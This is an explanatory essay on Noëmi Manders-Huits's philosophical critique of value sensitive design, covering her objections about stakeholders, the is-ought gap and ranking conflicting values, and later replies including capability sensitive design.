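# Noëmi Manders-Huits's critique of value sensitive design

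## What is value sensitive design, and why did a Delft philosopher examine it?

Value sensitive design (VSD) is a method for considering human values, such as privacy or fairness, throughout the design of a technology. Batya Friedman, a researcher at the University of Washington, and her colleagues developed it from the 1990s onwards, at first for computer systems. Noëmi Manders-Huits, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands, criticised it in *What Values in Design?* (2011; online 2010). The same text is chapter 5 of her doctoral thesis, *Designing for Moral Identity in Information Technology* (2010), which she published under the name Huits. She objected, roughly, that VSD requires designers to attend to values but gives no guidance on which values deserve attention or what to do when two of them conflict.

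In *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, Cociancig and Heuer (2026) found 474 studies from 2000 to 2024 that name value sensitive design in their abstracts. They still list Manders-Huits's objections among the method's unsolved problems.

### The method

VSD grew out of human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Engineers in that field already cared about users, but mostly about whether a system was easy to learn, efficient and reliable. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, VSD's founders Friedman, Kahn and Borning borrow an example of what this leaves out. Suppose a benefits office runs a program that catches fraudulent claims by asking applicants many personal questions and comparing the answers. Applicants might find the program easy to use and still object to it because it invades their privacy.

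The method is based on the claim that technology is not value-neutral, because the way people build a thing favours some values over others before anyone decides what to do with it. Manders-Huits opens her paper with the standard example, which the political theorist Langdon Winner made famous in 1980. Robert Moses, who planned much of twentieth-century New York, made the overpasses on the road to Long Island's beach too low for buses, so poorer people, who depended on buses, could not get to the beach. Scholars have since argued over whether Moses intended this.

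*ICT and Value Sensitive Design* (van den Hoven, 2007) describes a case in which software could lead to harm that its programmers had not foreseen. Some mapping programs fill in hollows in the landscape, because otherwise they cannot calculate which way water flows. Many of those hollows are isolated wetlands, home to species that live in few other places. The wetlands disappear from the map, and planners who rely on it may build over them.

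Friedman and her colleagues take an "interactional" view of values, rather than saying that a machine contains them. On this view, a design makes some uses easy and others hard, but how people use it also depends on their goals. For example, a shared online calendar that displays everyone's appointments in detail makes it easy to hold staff to account and hard to keep anything private, whatever the staff want.

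Friedman and colleagues define a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", and their examples include friendship, clean air and morning tea. Within this broad definition, they care most about values with moral import, those that bear on fairness, justice, welfare or virtue. They offer designers a list of thirteen: human welfare, ownership and property, privacy, freedom from bias, universal usability (making everyone a successful user), trust, autonomy, informed consent, accountability, courtesy, identity, calmness and environmental sustainability. The first nine, they explain, mostly rest on two traditions in moral philosophy, the ethics of duties and rights (deontology) and the ethics of good outcomes (consequentialism). They chose the other four for their connection with system design. Each value has a short working definition, and the list is unranked. Friedman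 and colleagues present it as a prompt for designers and concede that its entries overlap and that it leaves plenty out.

Value sensitive design has three parts. In a *conceptual* investigation, designers analyse the values at stake and work out whom the technology affects. In an *empirical* investigation, they use interviews, surveys or experiments to study what those people think and do. In a *technical* investigation, they examine how a technology supports or hinders the values, or build one that supports them better. Designers should repeat these investigations so that findings in one can correct the others.

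An early project on browser cookies shows how this goes. Cookies are small files that a website stores on a visitor's computer so as to recognise the visitor later. In 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that 59% of the websites collecting identifying information neither told their visitors nor asked them, while in a Harris poll of the same year 88% of users wanted to be asked. Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and their colleagues set out to build informed consent into a browser. They began with the concept, drawing on the Belmont Report, the American guidelines for research on human subjects, and arrived at five criteria:

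- disclosure: the user gets accurate information about likely benefits and harms;
- comprehension: the user understands that information;
- voluntariness: nobody coerces or controls the user;
- competence: the user has the mental, emotional and physical capacity to consent;
- agreement: the user has a clear chance to accept or decline, and can withdraw later.

Using these, they reviewed five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, the leading browsers of the time. The browsers had improved since 1995, but in 1999 both still accepted every cookie by default without notifying the user. Neither explained what harm or benefit a particular cookie might bring. So the team modified Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape, adding a sidebar that showed each cookie as it arrived, in red if it came from a third party and green otherwise. Clicking an entry opened a tool for managing that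 cookie.

Trials of the new design then revealed a problem that the five criteria didn't cover. When a browser keeps interrupting people to ask for consent, they learn to answer without thinking, and their consent then means very little. The team added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, so an empirical finding changed the concept they had started from.

This example makes VSD look good, but it was a rather easy case. The researchers had chosen informed consent before they began, research ethicists had already worked out what it requires, and the main competing value was convenience. Most projects also don't repeat the phases so neatly. Of the 37 applications of VSD to AI that Cociancig and Heuer reviewed, only one reported repeating any phase.

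The founders also ask designers to consider both *direct stakeholders*, who interact with a technology or its output, and *indirect stakeholders*, who are affected by it without using it. With computerised medical records, doctors, nurses and insurers are direct stakeholders, while patients are indirect stakeholders whom designers have often neglected. Friedman's group also studied large screens that could give a windowless office a live view of the plaza outside. The indirect stakeholders were the people walking across the plaza, who were mostly unaware that they were on camera. The team surveyed 750 of them and found that more women than men worried about their privacy.

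A designer could hardly have known that without asking. But the survey doesn't determine how much the worry should count against the office worker's pleasure in the view. Manders-Huits pressed questions of this kind.

### A critique from inside

Manders-Huits's thesis was part of a TU Delft research programme, "Values in Engineering and Society", that built on VSD. Her supervisor, the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, was one of VSD's chief promoters. His slogan was "frontloading ethics", meaning that moral reflection should happen while engineers are still choosing requirements, specifications and standards, before problems appear and options narrow. He also argued that information technology is "constitutive", meaning that it partly makes health care, education or public administration what they are. If so, promises about privacy or patient-centred care are empty until someone builds them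 into the systems.

Van den Hoven also made a larger claim for VSD than its founders, who had presented it as an approach to the design of technology. In the abstract of a talk, *Values, Design and Information Technology*, he called it "a way of doing ethics". People who use a design method can bring their own answers to hard moral questions, but anyone who offers a way of doing ethics should give some account of how to reach those answers. Manders-Huits quotes a version of this phrase and says she means to investigate this claim.

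Manders-Huits examined VSD because she needed a way to build a moral requirement into software, and VSD was the prime candidate. Her thesis is about identity management, the software with which organisations register people, control what they may access and sort them into profiles. In the earlier chapters she argues that such systems should make room for a person's own perspective on who they are, a requirement she calls "moral identification".

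*Science and Engineering Ethics* had already put the chapter online when Manders-Huits defended her thesis on 25 June 2010. She judged VSD attractive but not yet fit for the job. Her five reasons concern how it identifies stakeholders, how it joins empirical to conceptual work, whether it derives "ought" from "is", what it means by a value, and its lack of an ethical theory for settling conflicts.

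Manders-Huits had made at least one of these criticisms three years earlier, in *All we'd like to say about IT and its consequences for our lives* (2007), which she wrote with Paul Sollie. The paper is listed in the programme of ETHICOMP, a computer-ethics conference held at Meiji University in Tokyo on 27–29 March 2007. They wanted a method for judging new technologies morally, and used online social worlds (Second Life and the Dutch network Hyves) and electronic democracy as test cases. They considered VSD one of the most promising methods, but thought it implicitly invited designers to infer what is morally right from what the public happens to value. They said it therefore "runs the risk" of the naturalistic fallacy, here the step from the fact that people value something to the conclusion that they ought to. They argued that someone using VSD alone can recognise and describe the values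 in a technological practice but has no standpoint from which to criticise them. They proposed complementing VSD with an ethical theory, as Manders-Huits still did in 2010.

### Two attempts outside the laboratory

On 5 March that same month, Zimmer (2007), in the blog post *CEPE 2007*, announced that he and Manders-Huits would present another line of criticism at a conference in San Diego, in a paper on the difficulty of working with technical designers. Michael Zimmer is an American scholar of information studies, and the two had attended a workshop on values in design at Santa Clara University in 2005. A later version of their paper, Manders-Huits and Zimmer (2009), in *Values and Pragmatic Action*, uses "value-conscious design" as a collective name for VSD and similar approaches. It reports what happened when Manders-Huits and Zimmer each tried to practise value-conscious design on a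 real project.

Manders-Huits joined a Dutch project to build a user-profiling infrastructure, a system for sharing customer profiles between organisations. An online bookshop, for instance, could pass a customer's profile to a film rental company, which would then guess what films the customer might like. The police might find such profiles useful too. The project had invited a team of ethicists to take part, and she sat in on design meetings, went through the ethical literature and identified points where the designers could protect privacy.

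The ethicists found it very hard to turn moral considerations into requirements that engineers could implement, especially for a system that was still taking shape. Then a new management team arrived that was less interested in the ethical work. When the project had to speed up, the managers saw it as the complicated and slow part, and dropped it.

Zimmer's case was vehicle safety communication in the United States. Seven large car makers and the Department of Transportation were developing a system in which cars would warn one another and roadside equipment of hazards and likely collisions. Each car would send a message ten times a second, which could include its location, the time, its speed and an identifier. Zimmer saw that anyone who collected these messages could reconstruct where a driver had been, when, and by what route. He talked to the project's managers and engineers, got access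 to technical papers and circulated his findings.

Zimmer raised some awareness of the problem but achieved little more. Some designers believed that encrypting the data was enough protection, although encryption doesn't restrict what legitimate receivers store. Others saw no threat to privacy at all. The project rejected some techniques that would have protected drivers better, apparently because of cost and efficiency. Working groups cancelled their privacy workshops, and staff changes and legal concerns hindered longer cooperation with sympathetic designers.

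Manders-Huits and Zimmer attribute the difference between these failures and the earlier successes largely to where the work was done. The cookie project and others like it took place in universities, among people who already wanted to design for values. This explanation is plausible, but the Dutch case complicates it, because the ethicists there were invited and the trouble began before the managers changed. Better philosophy might have helped translate values into requirements, but it is harder to see how it would have swayed a manager facing a deadline. Both accounts are also first-hand reports by the people whose advice went unheeded, and the engineers might remember events differently. The two cases show that such difficulties occur, but they can't establish how common they are.

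The pair drew three challenges from the two cases. One is to justify a value framework, which requires a team to decide whether it is considering only the engineers' values or also those of managers, contractors and customers, and to state the moral position it starts from. Another concerns the *values advocate*, a design team member whose job is to make value choices explicit and justify them. Engineers have to accept that this person has some real expertise, and it isn't obvious who qualifies or how much authority the job should carry.

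The remaining challenge is that values compete. Daniel Howe and Helen Nissenbaum had little need to worry about profit or production costs when they made TrackMeNot, a free browser extension for hiding people's search histories from search engines. A company has to consider both, and must weigh privacy against efficiency, productivity and profitability.

Manders-Huits and Zimmer argued that designers should build in the values that well-considered ethical judgment supports, "possibly against the (uncritical) majority opinion". This asks a lot of a values advocate, who would need to explain to engineers why the majority is mistaken. In their 2009 article, Manders-Huits and Zimmer name no ethical theory that would provide the explanation, and they admit that they raise more questions than they answer.

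## Why does she say the method cannot tell which values count?

A values advocate who wants to overrule the majority needs to know whose views to collect, how to interpret them, and why some deserve more weight than others. In her thesis chapter, Manders-Huits finds that VSD offers very little help with these questions.

### Whom to ask

She begins with the problem of identifying stakeholders, which she admits any stakeholder analysis faces, including the kind a company does before it launches a product. Unlike a company that wants a profitable product, a team that claims to design for moral values can't stop at the obvious groups, because leaving people out may itself be unfair. The team has to work out whom the technology affects, how, and how badly, which gets harder as technologies become more complex. She also finds that VSD sets no threshold for how much input a team needs before it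 can claim to understand what stakeholders value.

The founders did have a rule of thumb, which she doesn't discuss. In 2006 Friedman and colleagues noticed that for some designs every human being could count as an indirect stakeholder. They advised designers to give priority to indirect stakeholders whom the technology affects strongly, and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. This is sensible advice, but if a system seriously harms a few people and slightly inconveniences a million, both groups qualify and the designer still has no way to compare them.

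Nobody can make the list complete, either. In *Ethics and technology design*, Albrechtslund (2007) objects that VSD seems to assume people will use a technology more or less as its designers intended. He calls this the "positivist problem". One of his examples is the telephone, which he says began as an aid for people with impaired hearing. If designers can't foresee all the uses of a technology, they can't foresee everyone it will affect. Manders-Huits mentions his argument in a footnote, though it would have strengthened her case here.

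Friedman and Hendry (2019) concede most of this in *Value Sensitive Design*, their book on the method, though they offer designers more help than before. They define stakeholders by role, so a police officer whose patrol car carries a camera is a direct stakeholder on duty, but an indirect one if a colleague's car films her on an evening walk. They also describe roles that recur across technologies, such as the "human data point", a person whose data a system records but who has no access to it, which makes designers less likely to overlook someone. But they say that no method guarantees a complete list, and that they have no "principled framework" for deciding whom to include or how to weigh people's interests. They also make the task bigger by including future generations, other species and sacred mountaintops among the possible stakeholders. The criticism therefore still holds, but it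 counts less against VSD in particular because every form of stakeholder analysis faces it.

### What the answers mean

Even if designers find the right stakeholders, they must still decide what to do with what they learn from them. Manders-Huits imagines a system that advises patients with aneurysms, weak spots in an artery that can burst. Patients fill in an online questionnaire and receive advice about their care, but they can't see how the system reached its conclusion and don't know the alternatives. A VSD team studies the system and learns that many stakeholders fear for their autonomy.

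She worries in part that patients may not understand the system well enough to judge it. What they mean by autonomy is also unclear. One patient might want an explanation of the advice, another a list of other treatments, and another a conversation with a doctor before anything happens. Each wish would require a different change to the system, and the team can't choose between them by counting how many patients are worried.

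Her real example is *Users' conceptions of risks and harms on the Web*, a study by Friedman, Nissenbaum and colleagues of what people fear on the web. By her account, 67% of the participants feared security problems and 49% feared privacy problems, but the researchers had not properly defined either term. The 67% may therefore not all have feared the same thing, and their fear is hard to compare with the fear about privacy. She adds that the researchers themselves found it difficult to draw conclusions.

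This example is weaker than it looks. The researchers interviewed 72 people for two hours each rather than sending out a questionnaire. They chose 24 each from a rural community in Maine, a professional suburb in New Jersey and a high-technology community in California. If everyone answered, her percentages come to about 48 and 35 people. An interviewer can learn a good deal in two hours about what someone means by security, and the same team studied that question. Friedman, Hurley and colleagues, in *Users' conceptions of web security*, report on 72 interviews in the same three communities, which also included a drawing task. Nissenbaum, Friedman and Felten (2001), in *Computer Security*, discuss a tension between different ways of conceiving the goals of security, so the group clearly knew that the word was ambiguous.

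Still, one result of the interviews supports Manders-Huits's argument. Many participants misjudged whether a web connection was secure, and if people make that mistake, their fears don't reliably show where the danger is.

Friedman and colleagues also offer advice that addresses part of her complaint. They suggest that interviewers first work out criteria for the value, then ask about a concrete situation instead of asking "What is privacy?", and keep asking why. An elderly person who dislikes a home surveillance system might explain that she doesn't mind her family knowing that she has visitors, but doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. A designer can use that answer, but it doesn't settle whether the family's wish to know should ever take priority.

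Manders-Huits would replace surveys with deliberation, because people change their minds as they learn more and often disagree. This would help with ignorance and ambiguity. But a group can deliberate carefully and still agree on something unjust, so deliberation does not answer her next objection.

### From "is" to "ought"

Her argument about the naturalistic fallacy goes roughly like this:

1. In the empirical investigation, designers find out what stakeholders value.
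2. Designers who use VSD assume that, once they know this, they know what they ought to do.
3. But the fact that people value something doesn't show that they ought to value it, or that anyone ought to build it.
4. So designers who take stakeholders' views as their moral guide draw a conclusion that their evidence doesn't support.

She calls this mistake the "naturalistic fallacy", which is not quite the right name. The British philosopher G. E. Moore introduced the term in *Principia Ethica* (1903) for the mistake of identifying goodness with some natural property, such as being pleasant or being desired. His test was to ask of something that people desire, "But is it good?" This is a sensible question, and he thought it wouldn't be if "good" simply meant "desired".

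In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality infer claims about what ought to be from claims about what is, without explaining the step. Someone who accepts that "good" doesn't mean "desired" avoids Moore's mistake, but still makes the one Hume described if they draw a moral conclusion directly from a survey. The argument above is Hume's. Manders-Huits conflates the two mistakes, as Friedman and colleagues had before her when they explained "'is' does not imply 'ought'" as the naturalistic fallacy.

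That gloss comes from the 2006 passage on which she bases her argument. In it, Friedman and colleagues cite Moore and agree that facts don't logically entail values. They conclude that an empirical account of the external world is not enough to ground values, which depend on "the interests and desires of human beings within a cultural milieu". Manders-Huits italicizes these last words. She takes them to express a sociological view of values rather than an ethical one, and says this view conflicts with Moore's.

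She has found a real confusion. What people in a culture desire is itself a fact, so if facts don't entail values, appealing to desires can't close the gap. But the claim can be read more mildly, because a few lines earlier Friedman and colleagues define a value as whatever people consider important in life. Values in that sense obviously depend on desires, and saying so describes what people care about without claiming that it is good.

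Other texts by the founders support the milder reading. Friedman plainly rejects the step from "is" to "ought" in *Value Sensitive Design*, an undated entry in an online collection of design advice. She holds that values such as justice and human dignity have moral standing whether or not a particular group upholds them. Her example is slavery, which doesn't become acceptable just because some group believes in it and practises it.

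The idea also appears among the seven features that, in Albrechtslund's summary, the founders claimed for VSD in 2002. One of them is a commitment, drawn from ethical theory, to certain universal values regardless of casual opinion. Manders-Huits quotes the first four items of what appears to be the same list and stops before this one. The founders' 2006 paper lists eight features and no longer includes it, so someone who had read only that paper could fairly have missed their view, but she seems to have seen the earlier list.

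Her argument also depends on the claim that designers assume they will know what to do once they know what people value. She calls this assumption implicit and names no project that made it, but Friedman and colleagues came close in their plaza study. They found that more women than men worried about the cameras, and concluded that future designs "need to be responsive" to the difference. A survey can support that "ought" only with a further premise, which the team left unstated, such as that designers should take people's reasonable fears about privacy seriously. Few would dispute that premise, but in other cases the unstated premise could be one that many people would reject.

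### Moral values and mere preferences

Manders-Huits objects that VSD offers no method for separating "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes and whims". She wants designers to distinguish descriptive values, which people consider important, from normative values, which they should consider important. Otherwise, she warns, designers can include any value that suits them or their customers. Her Delft colleague Ibo van de Poel makes a similar distinction between what people value and what is valuable.

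Her example is UrbanSim, a program that Paul Waddell, Alan Borning and their colleagues developed to simulate how a city will grow over twenty years or more under different policies. People bring different concerns to a decision such as whether to build a new freeway, including affordable housing, short commutes, property rights, room for businesses to expand and environmental justice. The team built a web interface with a large collection of indicators, such as how many acres of rural land become urban each year, or how travel divides between cars and public transport. Each person selects the indicators relevant to their concerns. Manders-Huits finds the project praiseworthy, but it gives a quick drive to work the same standing as environmental justice.

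However, she leaves out an important part of the design. Friedman and colleagues explain that the team chose three moral values that the simulation itself had to support: fairness (in particular freedom from bias), accountability and democracy. The team kept these separate from the stakeholders' own values, which it deliberately left unranked because it thought a tool for democratic planning shouldn't favour one set of values in advance. These commitments affected the software. To avoid favouring cars over walking, for example, the team had to model the city at a finer scale than car traffic alone requires.

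So the designers of UrbanSim treated three values differently from the rest, and they did not choose those three by poll. They left the others to public debate, which is arguably where such questions belong. But Friedman and colleagues give no argument for choosing these three. A team working for a less democratic city might commit itself to order, efficiency and growth, and the method includes no test that would rule out that choice.

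The founders also had a criterion for moral values, which Manders-Huits doesn't mention. Friedman and Hendry recount that in a 1997 book Friedman borrowed the psychologist Elliot Turiel's division of social judgments into moral, conventional and personal ones. A judgment is moral if people justify it by appealing to justice, fairness, rights or welfare. Wearing a bathrobe is normally a personal choice, but many people would consider it morally wrong to wear one to a dignitary's funeral, because it shows disrespect. A designer can use this criterion to separate moral judgments from whims, but not good moral judgments from bad ones, since even a slaveholder's defense of slavery counts as a moral judgment if he appeals to his property rights.

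Manders-Huits also finds the definitions of particular values too thin. Friedman and Kahn in effect define autonomy as the ability to plan, decide and act in whatever way one thinks will serve one's goals. She considers this too general to design with, and her own medical example supports this, although she doesn't use it here. A patient who follows the opaque system's advice because he believes it will help him is autonomous by this definition, even if he never learns that other treatments exist. The founders could reply that such definitions are only starting points, and that the cookie project turned "informed consent" into six usable criteria. Manders-Huits allows that perhaps each project should work out its own definitions, but she still finds the founders vague.

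Her hardest question is about values across cultures. She quotes Friedman and Kahn's "middle position", that some values are universal but cultures express them differently. Friedman and colleagues give the example of the Inuit, whose conventions protect some forms of privacy even in an igloo without separate rooms. On this view, a design should be robust enough to uphold the value and adaptable enough for each culture to use it in its own way.

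Manders-Huits replies with the example of human dignity, a value any culture can endorse. People in one place take it as a reason to treat everyone equally, whatever their race or religion, while people in another assign different kinds of dignity to women and men, or to black and white people, and so use the same value to oppress. If both count as expressions of one universal value, agreement on that value is worth little. She calls the middle position "buck-passing" because the disagreement returns as soon as someone asks what dignity requires.

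A defender of VSD could say that the oppressive culture has misunderstood dignity, and that a design serving its practices fails to uphold the value. This seems right, but the defender would then have to explain what dignity requires and why, which is what Manders-Huits is asking for.

The founders' evidence can't show which values count. Friedman and colleagues present their claim that certain values are universal as an empirical one, based on psychological and anthropological data. But by their own principle that facts don't entail values, even if every culture held a value, that alone wouldn't mean people ought to hold it. Manders-Huits's point about "is" and "ought" is stronger here than in the part of the chapter she devotes to it.

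### Why the founders leave the theory open

Friedman and Hendry name Manders-Huits among the critics who find their account of values underspecified. They still define a value as something that matters to people in their lives, but now add "with a focus on ethics and morality". They decline to say which ethics, arguing that moral philosophers won't settle their disagreements any time soon and that designers have to get on with their work in the meantime. One team may draw on Buddhist principles and another on duties or consequences. Friedman and Hendry now give no definitive answer on whether universal values exist.

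They also point out that other critics make the opposite complaint. In 2012, Borning, one of the method's founders, and Michael Muller suggested that it leaned too far towards universal values. Janet Davis and Lisa Nathan, who both trained in Friedman's laboratory, reviewed the criticisms of VSD. Friedman and Hendry's summary of that review includes the missing ethical theory and the status of universal values among the main disputes.

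Criticism from both sides doesn't show that a position is right. Disagreement among philosophers is a better argument for not building one theory into the method, since designers who rejected the theory would then have to reject the method too. But it doesn't justify a particular team doing without a theory, because the team will build one thing rather than another, and the people who have to live with it can reasonably ask why.

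Albrechtslund had warned that designers could in principle use VSD to put the values of Nazi Germany into practice, because the method seemed neutral between ethical theories. Friedman and Hendry grant that people can use VSD for harm but deny that it is neutral. It requires designers to consider everyone whom a technology significantly affects, and they think this commitment extends moral standing to all those people. This is a substantial reply, since engineers who ignored a regime's victims would not be following the method. But engineers could list the victims and then decide that other interests outweigh theirs, and Friedman and Hendry have admitted that they lack a principled way to weigh interests.

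Two years later, Hendry, Friedman and Ballard (2021) gave a more general defence in *Value sensitive design as a formative framework*. By "formative" they mean that the framework guides designers and shapes their work without laying down a procedure. They contrast this with prescriptive frameworks such as P7000, a standard then in draft at the engineering association IEEE, which ties particular methods to stages of software development. A formative framework still has some firm commitments, such as requiring designers to address the interests of both direct and indirect stakeholders.

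Hendry and colleagues don't discuss Manders-Huits, and their distinction answers only part of her critique. It explains why VSD has no fixed procedure for finding stakeholders or studying their values. But designers who are free to choose a procedure still need reasons for their choice. Hendry and colleagues' examples of guidance include deciding which stakeholders to emphasise and which to set aside when resources are limited. A designer can't do this without judging whose interests matter more.

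Perhaps it is too much to expect a design method to identify which values count. Brey (2009) classes VSD as an approach within computer science, not ethics. If he is right, van den Hoven was wrong to call it "a way of doing ethics", and Manders-Huits's critique applies more to his claim than to VSD's founders. But it still applies to the founders in part, because they promise to account for human values "in a principled and comprehensive manner". Designers who rely on that promise will want a principle for choosing between values, especially when two good ones conflict, a problem she raises in her fifth complaint.

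## What did she propose, and which ethical theory could fill the gap?

Manders-Huits's fifth complaint is that VSD contains no principle for ranking values. Even after a team has settled which values count, she argues, the method doesn't help it decide what to do when it can't serve all of them.

She returns to the system that advises aneurysm patients and names four values at stake. Doctors and patients need to be able to trust the system. It should collect no more private information than it needs, and keep that information safe. It should be free from bias, such as favouring one treatment because a drug company had secretly paid for this. Patients should be able to express what they want from their lives, which she treats as a matter of autonomy. She then asks who should rank these values, the majority of stakeholders or the designers.

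She gives no example of a conflict between any two of the four, but autonomy and privacy can conflict. The system can take account of what patients want from life only if designers include questions about it, and every answer adds sensitive information to the database. Adding questions to support patients' autonomy therefore takes away some of their privacy.

According to Manders-Huits, such conflicts have two sources. One is persistent disagreement between people, such as when patients want a long questionnaire and the hospital's lawyers want a short one. The other is a true dilemma, in which getting more of one value means accepting less of another. She doesn't develop the distinction, but it affects which solutions could work. Discussion might end a disagreement, but even a designer who worked alone and knew every fact would still face the dilemma.

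In 2006, the engineer Mary Cummings recommended VSD as a guide for people with no training in philosophy or ethics. Manders-Huits agrees that such people can use it to bring ethical considerations into a design, but thinks they need ethical theory and expertise to do it well.

### Value-conscious design

She proposes adding four requirements to VSD. She calls the result "value-conscious design", a name she and Zimmer had used for a whole family of methods.

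1. The team states its overall moral aim, including whether it cares about values in general or mainly about moral ones.
2. It says which ethical theory it is using, and justifies its design decisions accordingly.
3. For each project, it specifies whose values it will consider, which empirical methods it will use and why, and how it will get from the findings to action.
4. Someone monitors the process, such as a values advocate who gives reasons for including some stakeholders and leaving out others, spells out conflicts and trade-offs, and checks decisions against the moral aim.

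Most of Manders-Huits's proposal is a reasonable demand for openness. Only the second requirement could provide a ranking of values, but she names no theory to meet it and says only that ethical theories are sources of moral arguments. This limits her proposal a good deal, because a team that followed all four steps would know it needed a reason for preferring privacy to autonomy but would have to find that reason elsewhere.

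In the epilogue of her thesis, she urges designers of identity technology to adopt a "moral attitude" of epistemic modesty (roughly, not presuming to know people from their data), diligence and restraint. She draws two principles from it: collect as little data as possible, and define a system's purpose and keep to it. In the aneurysm case, these would count against the extra questions. However, she offers them for one kind of technology, and designers can't use them to decide when another value should outweigh privacy.

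In chapter 6, a later version of her paper with Zimmer, the two do apply rival theories to the case of search engines, which keep records of what people look for. A deontologist could hold Google to its motto, "Don't be evil", and argue that it has a duty to protect users' privacy. A consequentialist could accept Google's argument that users gain more from personalised results than they lose. Manders-Huits and Zimmer conclude that they must confirm the first argument and confront the second, so they seem to have decided in favour of privacy before consulting either theory.

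A consequentialist needn't side with Google, either. The chapter also mentions that AOL had released users' search histories without properly anonymising them, and a consequentialist would have to count the harm from releases like that. Two consequentialists could still disagree because they expected different consequences.

### Who should do the ethical analysis?

In their 2009 article, Manders-Huits and Zimmer describe three ways for a values advocate to work. An *authoritarian* advocate makes the moral decisions and imposes them from above, often through confrontation. A *supporting* advocate points out when a decision involves values and what the alternatives are, but recommends none of them and may have little influence. An advocate in the *leadership* role educates the team about value choices and, where necessary, argues strongly for particular options.

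They prefer leadership because the team shares responsibility for its choices, while the advocate still takes the initiative. Chapter 6 of the thesis renames this role "collaborative" and makes the advocate an equal member of the team.

They illustrate the roles with two reports on search engines from 2007. Privacy International strongly criticised the companies, especially Google, and industry experts called its report biased and poorly researched. The Center for Democracy and Technology reported that the companies were competing to protect privacy, and critics dismissed its study because some of those companies funded it. But both groups were advocating from outside, so their troubles are little evidence of how a colleague would fare inside a design team. Leadership also requires authority that an advocate can't create alone. In the Dutch project, for example, new managers dropped the ethical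 work.

Manders-Huits and Zimmer expect a philosopher in the advocate's role to be better at clarifying and justifying values, and a social scientist to be better at empirical research. They would like a team to have both, but fear that two outsiders would meet more than twice the resistance that one would. The advocate must also know enough engineering to judge what is feasible. In a footnote, they suggest training engineers in ethics instead, but don't pursue the idea.

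Having an ethicist on the team doesn't commit it to any moral position. Donia and Shaw (2021), in *Ethics and Values in Design*, reviewed 18 approaches and rated VSD "weak" in its moral claims because it leaves designers to choose among values and theories. They gave the same rating to "ethicist as designer", which puts an ethicist on the design team, because it relies on that person's knowledge and not on any particular theory. They call an approach "strong" only if it names the values or theories designers ought to use, so value-conscious design wouldn't be strong either.

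### Principles between theory and cases

Eight years after Manders-Huits's article first appeared, Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren accepted her diagnosis in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments* (2018). They proposed that designers use a *mid-level ethical theory*, a set of principles for one domain, such as medicine or technology. Jacobs is a philosopher at Eindhoven University of Technology, and Huldtgren had co-written a 2013 version of the founders' main paper.

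They argue against starting from a single general principle, such as the utilitarian rule to maximise utility or Kant's categorical imperative. Such principles are often too abstract to determine what to do in a particular case. Two utilitarians on the aneurysm project could disagree about the length of the questionnaire.

They also argue against reasoning from cases alone, where an ethicist compares a new case with an old one that people have already firmly judged. Any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others, so the ethicist needs a principle to decide which similarities matter, and nobody else can check her reasoning if she doesn't state that principle.

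A mid-level principle creates an obligation that holds unless an equal or stronger one conflicts with it. To apply the principle, a team has to specify who should do what, to whom, when and by what means. Jacobs and Huldtgren think this makes mid-level principles concrete enough to guide action. They also expect people with different moral theories to agree on these principles. A utilitarian and a Kantian, for instance, can both accept that the autonomy of research subjects should be respected, though for different reasons.

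They set three requirements for a suitable theory:

- explanatory power: it gives some insight into the purpose of morality and how principles, rules and rights relate to obligations;
- justificatory power: it supplies grounds for moral claims and for putting one value before another;
- simplicity and practicability: people who aren't expert ethicists can understand and apply it.

They name three candidates: Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's principles of biomedical ethics, the capability approach, and Martin Peterson's geometric account of moral principles.

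Jacobs and Huldtgren concede that people may rank, specify and balance the same principles very differently, and that it is unclear how to justify a decision when principles conflict. This is a large concession, because justifying such decisions was the point of adding a theory. They reply that the other two kinds of ethics do worse, which may be true but doesn't remove the difficulty. The agreement they hope for doesn't help much either, because a utilitarian and a Kantian who both respect autonomy may still disagree about how much health to give up for it.

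Jacobs and Huldtgren also conclude that practitioners should be free to choose their own theory, which brings them close to Friedman and Hendry. Unlike Friedman and Hendry, they want a team to announce its principles at the start and keep to them. That would at least let outsiders see whose moral views had shaped the design.

### Ten capabilities and a chatbot

In *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies*, Jacobs (2020) went on to choose a theory, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's version of the capability approach, and work through an example. The economist Amartya Sen had pioneered the approach. A *capability* is a real opportunity to do or be something, such as being able to travel, and a *functioning* is actually doing or being it, such as travelling.

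Resources alone don't give people capabilities. A woman who buys a fitness tracker may live near a park and be fit enough to run, but if her neighbourhood is unsafe for a woman on her own, the tracker won't do much for her health. Jacobs calls such personal, social and environmental conditions *conversion factors*, and wants designers to study them for each group of users.

Nussbaum lists ten capabilities that she thinks every human being is entitled to: a life of normal length; health; bodily integrity; use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason, or forming one's own idea of a good life; affiliation with others; concern for other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. In her view, justice requires everyone to reach at least a threshold level of each.

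This gives designers one way to rank claims. Jacobs imagines a town hall with two steps and a raised doorsill at the entrance. Wheelchair users can't get in, so the building fails to bring them to the threshold of control over their political environment. On her view, this points to an injustice, even if the steps suit everyone else.

Jacobs's main example is a hypothetical chatbot that offers therapy to people with depression or anxiety. In the conceptual investigation, the design team selects the capabilities at stake. Jacobs suggests six: health, emotions, affiliation, play, practical reason and control over one's environment. The team also looks for conversion factors, such as whether users can put troubling thoughts into writing and whether they have somewhere private to do it. In the empirical investigation, the team discusses these capabilities and conversion factors with stakeholders,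 and later shows them prototypes.

In the technical investigation, the team turns each capability into norms and each norm into design requirements. Jacobs derives from the capability of affiliation the norm that people should be able to have confidential conversations, which leads to a requirement to encrypt messages so that only the user can read them. She derives from the capability of health the norm that professionals should guide people with mental illness. That norm could require clinicians to monitor the same messages, which would conflict with the encryption requirement.

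Nussbaum holds that people can't trade one of the ten capabilities against another, and that when they can't secure them all, "it becomes a purely practical question what to do next". Jacobs therefore looks for a design that serves both. The messages could stay encrypted while users get a panic button to summon a professional, or name an emergency contact in advance. Alternatively, a test at the start could direct people with severe problems to a human.

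These are good ideas, and a team might well miss them if it assumed it had to choose between privacy and health. But a panic button only helps users who press it, and some people in a crisis won't. A test at the start can't detect someone whose condition worsens a month later. The team must still decide how much danger to accept to protect confidentiality, and Nussbaum's list doesn't settle that.

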